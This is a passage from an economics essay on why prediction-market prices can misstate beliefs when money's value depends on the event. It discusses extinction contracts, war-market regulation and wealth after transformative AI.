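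Kadane and Winkler found especially extreme results in a market at equilibrium, probably because a trader who has already bought as many contracts as she wants is indifferent to buying another at the market price. At small stakes, each of the three methods would then return that price, whatever she believed. A researcher who tried to check Kalshi's price by paying one of its traders according to a scoring rule could get the same distorted number again.

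### Remedies that use other choices

Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking people about imaginary situations in which the questioner fixes the odds. The builder supposes that a recession has an even chance, so his own forecast doesn't affect his answer. He then chooses between an extra $10 if the recession comes and a larger sum if it doesn't. If he is indifferent when the larger sum is $40, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to him in a recession, so k is 4. Combined with his break-even price of 50 cents, this implies that his actual belief in a recession is 20 percent.

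Karni and Philippe Mongin show in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* that a version of the method built on one arbitrarily chosen set of odds doesn't guarantee a unique probability. The version that does guarantee one also has people compare situations with different odds. For example, the husband might have to say whether he prefers "$100 and the operation succeeded" to "$0 and the operation failed", with each presented as certain. Nobody can face that choice, so the answer can't be backed with money.

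Asking people what money would be worth to them in each outcome can at least show why they won't bet. If a husband says that $100 would be worth nothing to him once his wife was dead, his refusal to bet on her death doesn't mean he thinks she is safe. But we still can't tell how likely he thinks her death is, because no sum of money in that outcome can be compared with a sum in the other. The method also needs people who will answer carefully and can imagine the event. Traders on an exchange are mostly anonymous, and few people have a clear idea of what $100 would mean to them in an economy ten times the size of today's.

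Karni kept looking for a definition based on choices, and offers one in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs* (2007). Baccelli argues that real choices can't fully solve the problem when the person has no influence over the event. The husband who would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died makes the same bets as a man who values money equally in both outcomes and thinks his wife's death 33 percent likely.

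Drèze's remedy uses people who can influence the event. His example is an archer who can miss on purpose, which normally spoils a bet on whether he will hit the target but also provides information that an ordinary bet can't. Suppose he aims to hit until someone offers him $100 for missing, when he stops caring where the arrow goes. If someone then adds a $10 prize for hitting, and it now takes $120 for missing to make him stop caring, $10 after a hit is worth as much to him as $20 after a miss. So k is about 2 (own calculation, assuming that aiming either way takes him no effort).

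This is difficult because an observer usually can't see how hard someone is trying. According to a survey by Dreze and Rustichini, such choices generally narrow a person's beliefs to a set of probabilities, and only in some cases to a single one. Most traders also have no influence over a recession, a war or the arrival of AGI. The few who do, such as a central banker or the head of an AI company, are the people an exchange has most reason to keep out.

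### Remedies that use evidence or another prize

Another approach is to measure how much money helps people who have already lived through the event. Amy Finkelstein, Erzo Luttmer and Matthew Notowidigdo did this for illness in 2013, using survey data on older Americans. They used reported well-being as a stand-in for utility and compared how much it fell among richer and poorer people as their health worsened. If money matters less to the sick, the gap in well-being between rich and poor should narrow. They found that when the number of a person's chronic diseases rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between people), the marginal utility of consumption fell by 10 to 25 percent.

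That corresponds to a k between 0.75 and 0.9. Someone who thought such a decline in her health 50 percent likely would break even at 43 to 47 cents on a contract that paid a dollar if it happened (own calculation). The correction is modest, but it relies on a reported feeling as a measure of utility and, above all, on a large number of people who have been ill. Widowhood and unemployment could be studied in the same way. Nobody has yet lived through transformative AI, and the closest substitutes, such as lottery winners, get rich while everybody around them stays the same.

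It would be simpler to pay in something whose value doesn't depend on the event. Then k is 1 by design, and the price gives the probability directly. For the sick woman's husband, this might be a donation to a charity abroad that he would care about equally either way. But one can't assume that a given prize is neutral. In the currency example, dollars and yen can't both keep the same value at every exchange rate. Choosing a neutral prize requires evidence about its value in each outcome, although this may be easier to find for some prizes than for money. Paying in lottery tickets doesn't solve the problem, since the tickets eventually pay out money in the same world. If the event leaves nobody to receive a prize, no prize is neutral.

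### A check to run before converting a price

Anyone turning a price into a probability can start with evidence about k that doesn't come from the price itself. This could be a record of how people fared in similar events, traders' answers to Karni and Schmeidler's questions, or an outside probability estimate for a similar event that recurs, like those from the weather models behind catastrophe bonds. Converting the price at both ends of the range of k that the evidence allows then gives a range of probabilities.

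Suppose three contracts each trade at 30 cents. The first is on a company's quarterly earnings, which barely affect anybody's wealth. If k is between 0.9 and 1.1, the price implies a belief of 28 to 32 percent. The second is on a recession. If k, estimated from data on lost jobs and lower spending, is between 1.1 and 1.5 for the people who trade the contract, the price implies a belief of 22 to 28 percent. The third is on an event that would make everybody ten times richer. If relative risk aversion is between 1 and 4, the price implies a belief of 81 to nearly 100 percent. In the last section's example, where a tenth of the possible versions were bad, it implies about 51 percent (own calculation).

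For that last contract, the figures for k come from a formula and a guess about risk aversion, and there is no record to check them against. Anyone who chooses k to make the price agree with a forecast they already find plausible will just get that forecast back, whatever the price is.

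## Reading prices when extinction would prevent payment

After human extinction, nobody would be there to spend a dollar, so k is zero and a price can't be converted to a probability. If an event instead made everybody ten times richer, an extra dollar would still be worth something, so a price would still imply a range of beliefs, though possibly a wide one.

### YES and NO on extinction

When k is zero, the odds rule gives market odds of zero whether traders think extinction by 2040 has a 1 percent chance or a 90 percent chance. The rule therefore can't be reversed to infer their beliefs from the price. A price of zero gives zero divided by zero, and any price above zero gives a probability of 100 percent, even though anyone paying that price must have a reason other than the payout.

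One such reason is that she might hope to resell YES during the next scare. But whoever buys it from her will have the same problem. Just before settlement, a YES share is worth nothing to anybody, since it pays only if its holder is dead. A buyer who understands this won't pay for it the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to today. Real traders don't all think this far ahead, so YES may still trade at a few cents and jump on bad news. The jump then reflects what traders expect other traders to pay, which may have little to do with how likely they think extinction is.

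NO has the opposite property. A NO share on extinction by the end of 2040 pays a dollar in every future in which its holder is around to spend one. So does a government bond that pays a dollar on the same day. At 4 percent interest, a dollar 14 years away costs 58 cents, so NO is also worth 58 cents (own calculation). It is worth that to a woman who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and to a man who puts it at 40 percent. The man may not want to save much for 2040, but that makes him cut back on bonds as well as on NO shares, and he has no reason to prefer one to the other. NO is in effect a savings bond from an exchange, and its price depends on interest rates and on how far people trust the exchange. (If the exchange pays no interest on stakes, the long wait also puts a floor under the price at which anyone will sell YES, which is a separate distortion.)

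### Broken payments and disasters with survivors

A disaster can stop a contract from paying without killing everyone. A nuclear war might leave most people alive and still destroy the exchange, the banks or the dollar. A YES share on such a war would be nearly as worthless as one on extinction, because the survivors couldn't collect the money or couldn't buy anything with it. But they would still want food, fuel and perhaps another currency, so the price of a bet that paid in those things could reflect how likely traders thought the war was. An Australian who expected her government to outlast most others in a nuclear war would pay more for a YES share that paid in Australian dollars than for one that paid in American dollars. Changing the payout wouldn't help with extinction, because nobody would be left to use it.

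Most disasters leave the market working. Pietruska's *Catastrophe markets* describes Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on hurricanes, earthquakes and record heat. During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, which killed 31 people directly and did at least $76 billion of damage, Polymarket users bet more than $1.2 million on the fires' spread, duration and political fallout. The fires didn't threaten the exchange, and most bettors probably lived far away, so k was close to 1 for them. For a homeowner who bet on the fire reaching her street, k would have been well above 1, as it is for anyone buying insurance.

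A disaster that kills some of the traders falls in between. If the dead have no use for their winnings, k is the share of traders who survive, multiplied by the value of a dollar to the survivors relative to its value without the disaster. Suppose traders believe there is a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that would kill half of them. If a dollar is worth the same to the survivors as before, k is 0.5 and the contract trades at about 5 cents. If a dollar is worth twice as much to them, the two effects cancel, and the contract trades at 10 cents (own calculation). Traders who care about their heirs would value the contract more, since heirs can collect the winnings after a pandemic, though not after extinction.

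### How extinction risk changes other prices

Extinction also affects the prices of contracts on other events. To see how, suppose a contract pays a dollar if a die comes up 4, 5 or 6. Half the faces win, so a share is worth 50 cents. If a 1 cancels the bet and everyone gets their money back, only five faces count and three of them win, so a share is worth 60 cents.

The longer calculation gives the same answer. A buyer who pays q gets a dollar half the time, q back one time in six and nothing one time in three. She breaks even when q = 1/2 + q/6, so q is 60 cents. If other traders overlooked the cancellation rule and sold to her at 51 cents, she would make 7.5 cents a share on average (own calculation).

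In a real market, extinction plays the part of the 1. A trader who would otherwise have kept her money in savings until the settlement date loses nothing she could have used if everybody dies first. For her that outcome is as good as a refund, so she should ignore it and ask how likely the event is in the worlds where she survives. If other traders do the same, and a dollar is worth the same in all those worlds, the price of a contract on an event E is:

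price = P(E given survival) = P(E) × (1 − P(extinction given E)) ÷ (1 − P(extinction))

Here P is probability, and extinction counts only if it happens before settlement. For the die, the formula gives 0.5 × 1 ÷ (5/6), which is again 60 cents.

Extinction risk that is unrelated to the event doesn't affect the price. Suppose the die bet also has a 10 percent chance of cancellation whatever the roll. The chance of winning falls from 50 to 45 percent, and the chance that the bet counts falls from 83 to 75 percent, but 45 divided by 75 is still 60 percent. The risk of an asteroid strike therefore shouldn't change the price of a contract on the next election. A contract trades above the event's probability if extinction is less likely with the event than without it, and below if extinction is more likely. The extreme case is a contract on extinction itself, which the formula prices at zero because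 extinction is certain if the event happens.

War over Taiwan is a less obvious case. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, and a Chinese invasion would probably stop most of its work. That would slow AI development, which would lower the risk of extinction for a while in the view of anyone who thinks AI might kill everybody. Suppose a trader puts the chance of extinction before settlement at 3 percent overall and 0.2 percent if China invades. The formula multiplies her estimate for an invasion by 0.998 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. If she thinks an invasion has a 9 percent chance, she should pay about 9.3 cents.

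The next table shows how the effect grows with the extinction risk. It gives the price of an event that traders believe is 50 percent likely, in the two extreme cases where extinction is possible only if the event happens or only if it does not (own calculation).

| Chance of extinction before settlement | Price if extinction can happen only without the event | Price if extinction can happen only with the event |
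|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5 cents | 49.5 cents |
| 3% | 51.5 cents | 48.5 cents |
| 10% | 55.6 cents | 44.4 cents |
| 30% | 71.4 cents | 28.6 cents |

Many of the longest contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket settle within about a year. Few people put the chance of extinction within a year above a few percent, so for these contracts the correction for extinction is usually smaller than the fees and other biases. The correction could matter a lot for a contract that settled in 2040, if traders took the chance of extinction by then seriously.

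Recovering P(E) from the price requires both extinction probabilities, which no market supplies. Even the direction of the correction can be unclear. Passage of an AI safety law might be a sign that governments and companies are already being careful, which would raise the price of a contract on its passage. But frightened legislators might instead pass the law because a dangerous race was already under way, which would lower the price.

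### When the correction doesn't apply

The formula applies only if extinction would come before settlement. Suppose the American president has a button that launches every nuclear missile three weeks after he presses it, and that the launch would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. A contract pays a dollar if he presses the button by the end of the year, and traders think the odds are even. Applying the formula here would give a price of about 47 cents (own calculation). But the exchange would pay the winners before the launch, and they would have up to three weeks to spend the money. Anyone who sold YES at 47 cents would lose 3 cents a share on average. Similarly, if the AI safety law only makes AI safer years after it passes, it has no effect through this channel on the price of a contract that settles this December.

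The formula also treats a lost stake as a refund, which depends on what the trader would otherwise have done with the money. If she would have spent it on a good dinner before the end of the world, she has lost the dinner. Her break-even price is then the probability that the event happens *and* she survives to collect. In the die example, a 1 now costs her the stake, and the most she should pay is 50 cents. If she borrows the stake and owes nothing until after settlement, she repays only if she survives, and 60 cents is right again. (Someone who expects the end of the world can use the same fact to make a bet worth taking, by receiving money now and repaying it later, as in a loan.)

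A lender who also fears extinction would charge her more for the loan. We can reconcile the two figures by comparing the contract with a bond, for which Andrews and Farboodi provide a general result.

### Two assets that pay on the same date

Economists usually assume that the stochastic discount factor, the weight that turns a future dollar into money today, is above zero in every possible world. If it were zero in some world, investors could get for free an asset that pays out only in that world. Andrews and Farboodi let the weight be zero in two cases. One is extinction, after which nobody values a payoff. The other is a "post-scarcity" economy, where everybody can consume as much as they like and an extra dollar might not matter.

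Since an asset's price is an average of weight times payoff, worlds with a weight of zero add nothing to it. The price is therefore the probability that the weight is above zero, multiplied by the average of weight times payoff in the worlds where it is. Two assets that pay on the same date share the same probability, so it cancels when one price is divided by the other:

price of A ÷ price of B = average of (weight × payoff of A) ÷ average of (weight × payoff of B)

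Both averages cover only the worlds where a dollar still matters. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the probability that the weight is zero therefore doesn't affect this ratio.

Suppose a 1 in the die example means the end of the world, with no ordinary discount for waiting. To someone who could spend her money today, a bond that pays a dollar after the roll is worth 83 cents, and the contract on 4, 5 or 6 is worth 50 cents. The contract is therefore worth 60 percent as much as the bond, which is the probability of winning given survival. On an exchange where YES and NO together cost a dollar, the quoted price should be closer to 60 cents than to 50. NO, which wins on a 2 or a 3, is worth 33 cents today, and scaling 50 and 33 up to a dollar gives 60 and 40 (own calculation).

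Because of the same cancellation, traders cannot infer the chance of extinction before a given date from any set of contracts that all pay on that date. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if there is a permanent moon base by 2040 costs 20 cents, and a bond that pays $1 on the same day costs 50 cents. If fear of extinction rises and both prices fall by a tenth, to 18 and 45 cents, the ratio stays at 40 percent (own calculation). That ratio is a probability only if a dollar is worth the same with a moon base as without one.

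Interest rates are different because they compare a dollar today with a dollar later, so economists look for beliefs about extinction in bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi note that fear of a disaster that leaves survivors, and after which bonds still pay, can make safe bonds more valuable and lower interest rates, whereas fear of extinction raises them.

### Extinction markets on Manifold

In 2025 neither Kalshi nor Polymarket listed a contract on human extinction. Manifold, where people trade with play money, has had several. One is on whether humans will be extinct before 2030, and it resolves to NO if at least one human is alive on 1 January of that year.

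About seven years before that date, the market stood at around 14 percent. A trader who defended the figure multiplied a series of forecasts from Metaculus. They gave a 50 percent chance of an early form of AGI by the beginning of 2027 and a 48 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within three years. He put the chance that its arrival would go badly at 50 percent, the chance that an AI catastrophe would then kill at least 95 percent of people at 75 percent, and the chance that such a collapse would end in extinction at 40 percent. The product is 3.6 percent. He thought the true figure was much higher because the steps are correlated, but he also cited a Metaculus forecast of only 1.4 percent for extinction by 2100. Extinction by 2030 would also count as extinction by 2100, so at least one of the two figures must be badly wrong.

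The price is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. At 14 percent, a NO share cost 86 units of play money and would return 100 about seven years later, or about 2.2 percent a year (own calculation). Someone sure that humanity would survive could easily have found a better use for the money. YES buyers had even less to gain, and many of them probably just wanted to register an opinion, which costs little in play money. One trader noticed that the price was lower than in another Manifold market on whether *AI* would wipe out humanity. He blamed the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more likely than a broader event that includes it. He added that prediction markets are useful because they reward accuracy, but that these rewards work in the wrong direction on extinction.

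The traders also discussed whether anyone could collect. One complained that the rules covered only how the market would resolve to NO. The reply was that extinction would mean YES, though nobody could promise to carry out that resolution. Another trader noted that the rules count only biological humans, so the market should resolve to YES if everybody had been uploaded to computers by 2030. The uploaded winners could then collect, provided that Manifold still existed. In that case k would not be zero, and a small part of the YES price could reflect a real chance of being paid.

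Metaculus avoids part of the problem because its forecasters stake no money. It encourages them to give their true beliefs on questions where extinction distorts the incentives. But a forecaster who underestimates the risk of extinction will never lose points for it, so the honesty of these forecasts depends on goodwill.

### Contracts on war and nuclear weapons

Among real-money contracts, those on war come closest to covering extinction. In January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket's War Bets Draw Lawmaker Backlash and Legal Scrutiny* reported that most platforms refused direct bets on war but Polymarket listed contracts on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and on Russia capturing Ukrainian cities. A Polymarket contract on American strikes on Iran had drawn more than $18 million in trading.

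On 3 March 2026, Polymarket listed a contract on whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon by certain dates, and removed it a few hours later. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reported at least $650,000 in trading, while 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reported close to a million dollars. According to 404 Media, Polymarket removed the whole page, although many older bets remain on the site. Critics had warned that people with secret military information could profit.

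The price of that contract would have been fairly easy to interpret, because a single detonation would not necessarily end the payment system. If traders thought a detonation had a 2 percent chance, and that one detonation in ten would lead to a war that made payment impossible, the contract should have traded at about 1.8 cents instead of 2 (own calculation). The value of money to the survivors could affect the price more than this correction.

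American law limits which of these contracts can trade. The Commodity Exchange Act allows the CFTC to ban an event contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity, but only if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest, according to National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?* (2026). An older regulation banned such contracts outright, according to the Miami Herald. On 4 December 2026 the agency approved a final rule on how it will make these decisions. The rule will limit contracts on terrorism, assassination and war, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). It takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, according to Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting*. Democratic senator Adam Schiff plans to ask Congress to overturn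 the rule, but President Trump could veto the measure.

The CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), describes all contracts on terrorism, assassination and war as "highly likely to be against the public interest". It counts a single missile strike on Kyiv or a limited Chinese naval attack on Taiwan as war. A contract that could pay out because of a war also counts as a contract on war, unless its terms rule that out. Similarly, in the proposal's example, a contract on whether Nicolás Maduro will be out of office by a certain date counts as involving assassination unless it settles only on causes such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death. Kalshi had a similar problem in March with a contract on whether Iran's leader Ali Khamenei would be "out", and later offered refunds, according to BingX's *Polymarket withdraws $650K nuclear detonation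 market* (2026).

Under that test, a general contract on human extinction would also involve war and terrorism, since either could cause extinction. An exchange would have to restrict the contract to causes such as asteroids and natural pandemics. Under the proposal, a contract on whether oil closes above $120 a barrel would not involve war, even though a war could push the price that high, because the contract settles on a price that another exchange publishes.

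The CFTC doubted prices in war markets because the public lacks the secret information that would make those prices accurate, and because someone planning an attack could buy NO to make it look unlikely. These objections apply even to wars that leave every trader alive and solvent. The agency's rules cover only exchanges registered with it, so a foreign platform that serves no American customers could still list war contracts.

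## Estimating what money will be worth after transformative AI

Extinction makes a dollar worthless to everybody, so k is zero. Transformative AI that leaves people alive is harder to handle, because well-informed people disagree about whether a dollar would then be worth much less or much more than now. Often they are answering different questions: how much a dollar will buy, how much the extra goods will matter to whoever gets them, or whether anybody will still pay what they owe.

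For a contract that pays in dollars, k combines all three:

k = chance that the winner gets paid × buying power of a dollar × value of extra goods

The last two terms compare the world with the event to the world without it, and the formula assumes that the exchange pays reliably if the event doesn't happen. Suppose a trader thinks the exchange has an 80 percent chance of paying after transformative AI. She also expects a dollar to buy twice as much, and extra goods to matter a quarter as much to her. Then k is 0.8 × 2 × 0.25, or 0.4. If she thinks the event is 50 percent likely, she breaks even at about 29 cents. If she considered only falling prices, k would be 2 and her break-even price would be 67 cents (own calculation).

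Falling prices let each dollar buy more, but they also let people consume more, so extra goods matter less to them. Suppose AI makes everything ten times cheaper while a woman's income in dollars stays the same, and her relative risk aversion is 2. She consumes ten times as much, so extra goods matter a hundredth as much to her, but each dollar buys ten times as many, and k is 0.1. If the central bank keeps prices steady and her income rises tenfold instead, she lives equally well, but k is 0.01. If she thinks the event is 50 percent likely, a contract on it is worth about 9 cents to her in the first case and 1 cent in the second (own calculation). The earlier calculation for an event that makes traders ten times richer assumed steady prices. With falling prices and a relative risk aversion of 1, k would be 1 and the price would need no correction.

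Multiplying the three terms works only if they are unrelated, but exchanges are probably most likely to fail when people need money most. Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to be orderly, with a dollar mattering as much as before, or chaotic, with a dollar mattering four times as much. If the exchange pays 80 percent of the time in both cases, k is 2. If it always pays in the orderly case but only 60 percent of the time in the chaotic one, k is 1.7, although the overall chance of payment is the same (own calculation).

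### The case that money loses value

L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) disputes the common remark that money won't matter after AGI. Several readers replied that he had misread the remark. They expected money to still exist, but thought that saving now to spend after AGI was a bad plan. One of them argued that someone who saves half her income today may have to live in a cheap apartment instead of a nice house, which makes a real difference to her life, whereas she would give up very little by owning half a planet staffed by superintelligent servants instead of a whole one.

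The value of extra money after transformative AI is an extreme case of diminishing marginal utility, and it depends on what people want. People who only want comfort, food and health care run out of uses for money fairly quickly, but someone who wants to influence as much of the universe as possible never does.

Redistribution would also lower the value of an extra dollar, most of all for the poor. With a guaranteed income, winnings from a contract would no longer decide whether someone can pay the rent. L Rudolf L accepts that this could happen without much generosity. He calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to foreigners, their wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold before the transfers could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That is about 16 doublings, which would take eight years if wealth doubled every six months (own calculation)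 and centuries at today's growth rates. A guaranteed income for everyone therefore depends on very fast growth or on governments that choose to share.

Heise's *Investments are donations* reported in 2024 that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is trying to build AGI, used to display a warning to investors on its website. OpenAI warned that they could lose everything, advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", and said it was hard to tell "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, told 80,000 Hours that the donation wording came from the operating agreement of the subsidiary in which Microsoft had invested.

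OpenAI said only that it did not know whether money would still matter, though people often cite its warning as a prediction that it won't. The warning also covered risks that have nothing to do with the value of money. When it set up its for-profit arm, OpenAI (2019) capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Investors had to sign an agreement that the company's mission came first, even at the expense of some or all of their stake. A first-round investor might therefore have received less than her share of the profits from AGI even if every dollar kept its full value.

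The current version of OpenAI's *Our structure* no longer includes that warning. It says that all shareholders have owned ordinary stock since a reorganization announced in October 2025, and that they share proportionally in any growth. OpenAI probably made the change more because it needed to raise capital than because it had changed its mind about money after AGI. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes the old warning next to a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". (The light cone is everything that could ever be reached from here.) If Altman was right, a share in OpenAI could become extremely valuable.

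### The case that money gains value

Most people live on wages. If AI does their work more cheaply, they lose that income, and an extra dollar matters more to them even if the economy is booming. Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people with little savings might then be unable to support themselves.

Whether wages would fall depends on whether AI complements human work or replaces it. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describe both possibilities in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. If production still needs people, each extra machine adds less as machines accumulate, just as a third hammer isn't much use to a worker with two hands. Each hour of human work adds more, so wages rise, perhaps enormously. If robots can do everything, including build more robots, they stay useful however many there are, and the share of income that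 goes to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software and the like) rises toward 100 percent, compared with a historical 20 to 40 percent in rich countries.

The historical evidence favors the first possibility. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. They agree that this was true in the past but argue that full automation will change it. So the claim that wage earners will need money more depends on a forecast about technology. If some essential task still needs people, k could fall below 1 for workers as well as for shareholders.

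Few people have much wealth to fall back on if automation is complete. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and in 2022 about 42 percent held no stocks. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to do badly because they contribute nothing to producing chips, robots or energy. They note that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might eventually become much more valuable if people cover it with solar panels and robot factories.

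L Rudolf L adds that money would become better at buying talent. An investor today can hire many people and still lose to a small team with better ones. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, yet SpaceX has left his rocket company, Blue Origin, far behind. L Rudolf L claims that Blue Origin had more funding, which a commenter disputes. Once an AI can match a star researcher, anyone with enough computing power can run copies of it. The Intelligence Curse, a later version of the essay, calls the idea that money will matter less "exactly backwards".

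He also doubts that governments would keep sharing wealth. He argues that for about two centuries, states have grown richer and stronger by educating their people and letting them prosper. Once AI staffed the factories and the army, a state would gain nothing from this, and citizens could no longer pressure it by striking. Any basic income would then depend on the goodwill of whoever was in charge. He thinks democracy is the best protection, but notes that only about 13 percent of the world's people live in a liberal democracy. Some of his readers are more optimistic. One mentions that the blogger Scott Alexander expects the very rich to be generous to strangers, but thinks such generosity is too fragile to rely on.

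Some goods would stay scarce however much AI produced. Trammell and Patel give the example of quadrillionaires bidding for the world's most beautiful beach. Status is scarce by definition, since only one person can be the richest. In Patel's summary of their argument, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors end up "controlling all the galaxies". Commenters on L Rudolf L's essay suggest other uses for a fortune, such as living twice as long or buying greater intelligence and energy. If such things were for sale, an extra dollar might still be useful to a very rich person.

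But scarcity helps people who own capital more than people who win a fixed number of dollars. Suppose transformative AI makes everybody ten times richer and the price of a beach house rises from $1 million to $10 million. A stake in a fund that grew tenfold would buy the same share of the house as before, while a dollar from a contract would buy a tenth as much (own calculation). The same applies to galaxies. One commenter puts the world's wealth at about $500 trillion, so someone with $1 million owns two billionths of it. If world wealth grew a hundredfold, $1 million in winnings would be a hundredth of that share. Capital could therefore matter more than ever after AGI, even as a dollar payout mattered less.

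### Whether anyone will honor the claim

Even a winner who badly needs the money can collect it only if an exchange, a bank and a legal system still work, and whoever runs them still recognizes her claim. *Keeping capital is the challenge* accepts that capital will probably matter more after AGI, but adds that today's holdings will keep their value only if reliable information remains available. One commenter on L Rudolf L's essay thinks the important question is whether property rights hold, and whether their definition changes radically. Another compares cash, whose value depends on what central banks do, with a stake in a nuclear plant that powers AI systems. The plant should be very valuable if its owners get to keep it.

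Governments might also tax the winnings. Trammell and Patel argue that a high and progressive tax on capital would be almost the only way to limit inequality after full automation. If a government took half of every payout, k would halve for anyone who needed the money as much as before. A tax that paid for a basic income would lower k further, because the winner would need the money less.

AI companies have begun to warn shareholders about such possibilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing also mentions AI-specific taxes and greater economic disruption than earlier technologies caused, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Companies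 list nearly every conceivable risk when they sell shares, so the filing is weak evidence of how likely any of these risks is.

An event contract has an advantage over a share because it can pay within days of the event, perhaps before tax law or property rights have changed. But if it settles on an economic outcome, such as world output doubling within a year, the exchange has to survive the transformation before the contract can pay.

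### Maresca's race for wealth

If wealth determines who benefits from transformative AI, people have a reason to get rich before it arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models how they would act.

The model starts with identical households. Each year, a household earns wages and decides how much to consume and save. It can save by owning capital, which firms rent, or by lending to other households through bonds. Nobody knows when transformative AI will come, but all households agree on the probability that it comes in any given year.

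When it arrives, two things happen at once. Productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year, and AI workers replace all human ones. The total amount of labor stays the same, so the wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI workers. Each household's share depends on its wealth at that moment:

share of AI labor = (household's wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ ÷ (average of the same quantity over all households)

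The exponent λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth. At zero, every household gets the same share, as if the government had given each one an AI worker to replace its lost wages. At 1, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more AI labor. At higher values, small differences in wealth become large differences in income.

Suppose λ is 1, the average household owns $500,000 of capital, and AI labor will earn $100,000 a year per household. A household that saves an extra $5,000 before AI arrives is 1 percent richer than the others, so it gets an extra $1,000 a year of AI labor income, on top of the ordinary rent on its capital. But if every household saves an extra $5,000, each still gets $100,000 (own calculation). Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, since every household gives up consumption to get ahead of the others and none succeeds.

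The race raises interest rates because only capital counts toward a household's share. A household that lends money instead of buying capital loses the chance of a larger share, so it demands interest that covers both that loss and the rent it would have earned on capital. If bonds paid no more than capital, everybody would borrow to buy capital. The gap between the interest rate and the rent on capital widens when AI is more likely to arrive in the coming year, when λ is larger, and when AI labor will earn more.

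Maresca takes his probabilities from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. The table shows the one-year interest rates he calculates for the first year.

| λ | With Cotra's dates | With Metaculus's dates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no race) | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% |

The Metaculus forecasts give more weight to the next few years, which makes the race more urgent. Most of the effect comes from having a race at all, and raising λ from 1 to 4 adds little. When λ is 1, thirty-year rates also rise to a little over 12 percent in both cases, from 7.21 and 5.66 percent without the race.

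The figures of 10 to 16 percent depend on strong assumptions. Every household believes the forecasts, which Maresca concedes come from people who follow AI unusually closely. All households start equally rich, relative risk aversion is 1, and growth reaches 30 percent immediately. Households in the model also save about 80 percent of output at first, which he calls extreme. Real families have to pay rent and could not save nearly that much, so the true effect would be smaller. The model also fixes the number of AI workers and doesn't let saving bring AI forward. In practice, some of the savings would pay for data centers, which could make AI arrive sooner and give everybody more of it, so the race might not be entirely wasteful.

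Maresca's model is more useful for understanding when money matters. It fixes the shares of AI labor at the moment of invention, and only capital owned by then counts. If a YES contract pays a dollar the day after, its holder gets the money too late to buy a larger share. She could still benefit if the contract's price rose beforehand and she sold it to buy capital. If people could still buy ownership of AI for a few years after the announcement of AGI, a contract that paid on the announcement would give its winners money when they most wanted it, and k could be well above the figure estimated from consumption alone.

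### Why money may matter most in middling outcomes

Money is worth nothing if everyone is dead. So if we order possible futures from worst to best, the value of a dollar probably rises from zero to a peak somewhere in the middle and then falls.

The same holds for someone who wants to donate to AI safety. Her donation achieves nothing if no government acts and disaster is certain, and little if governments adopt excellent policies and the danger passes. It does the most good when decent policies have passed, or narrowly failed, and there is more work to do.

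The table applies this to a trader who thinks a contract on transformative AI has a 50 percent chance of paying. It shows how much a dollar would be worth to her in three versions of the event, relative to 1 if the event doesn't happen. The columns on the right show three forecasts of which version would follow (own calculation).

| Version of the event | Value of a dollar | Starting forecast | After good news | After bad news |
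|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody survives | 0 | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Wages vanish and the state helps little | 4 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Everybody shares in abundance | 0.05 | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| k | | 1.23 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Break-even price | | 55 cents | 31 cents | 30 cents |

The good news makes a generous basic income more likely, and the bad news makes extinction more likely. Either one makes the price fall by nearly half, although the trader is as sure as before that transformative AI is coming. An observer who read the price as a probability would wrongly conclude that she now thinks transformative AI is less likely.

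The peak also makes it hard to choose a side in related bets. Someone worried about AI might buy YES on a law that restricts data centers, reasoning that she is more likely to be alive to spend her winnings if it passes. Her reasoning is sound if the law would turn a likely disaster into an uncertain future. But if the law would lead to shared abundance, her money would be worth less to her if she wins.

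### A translator and a shareholder

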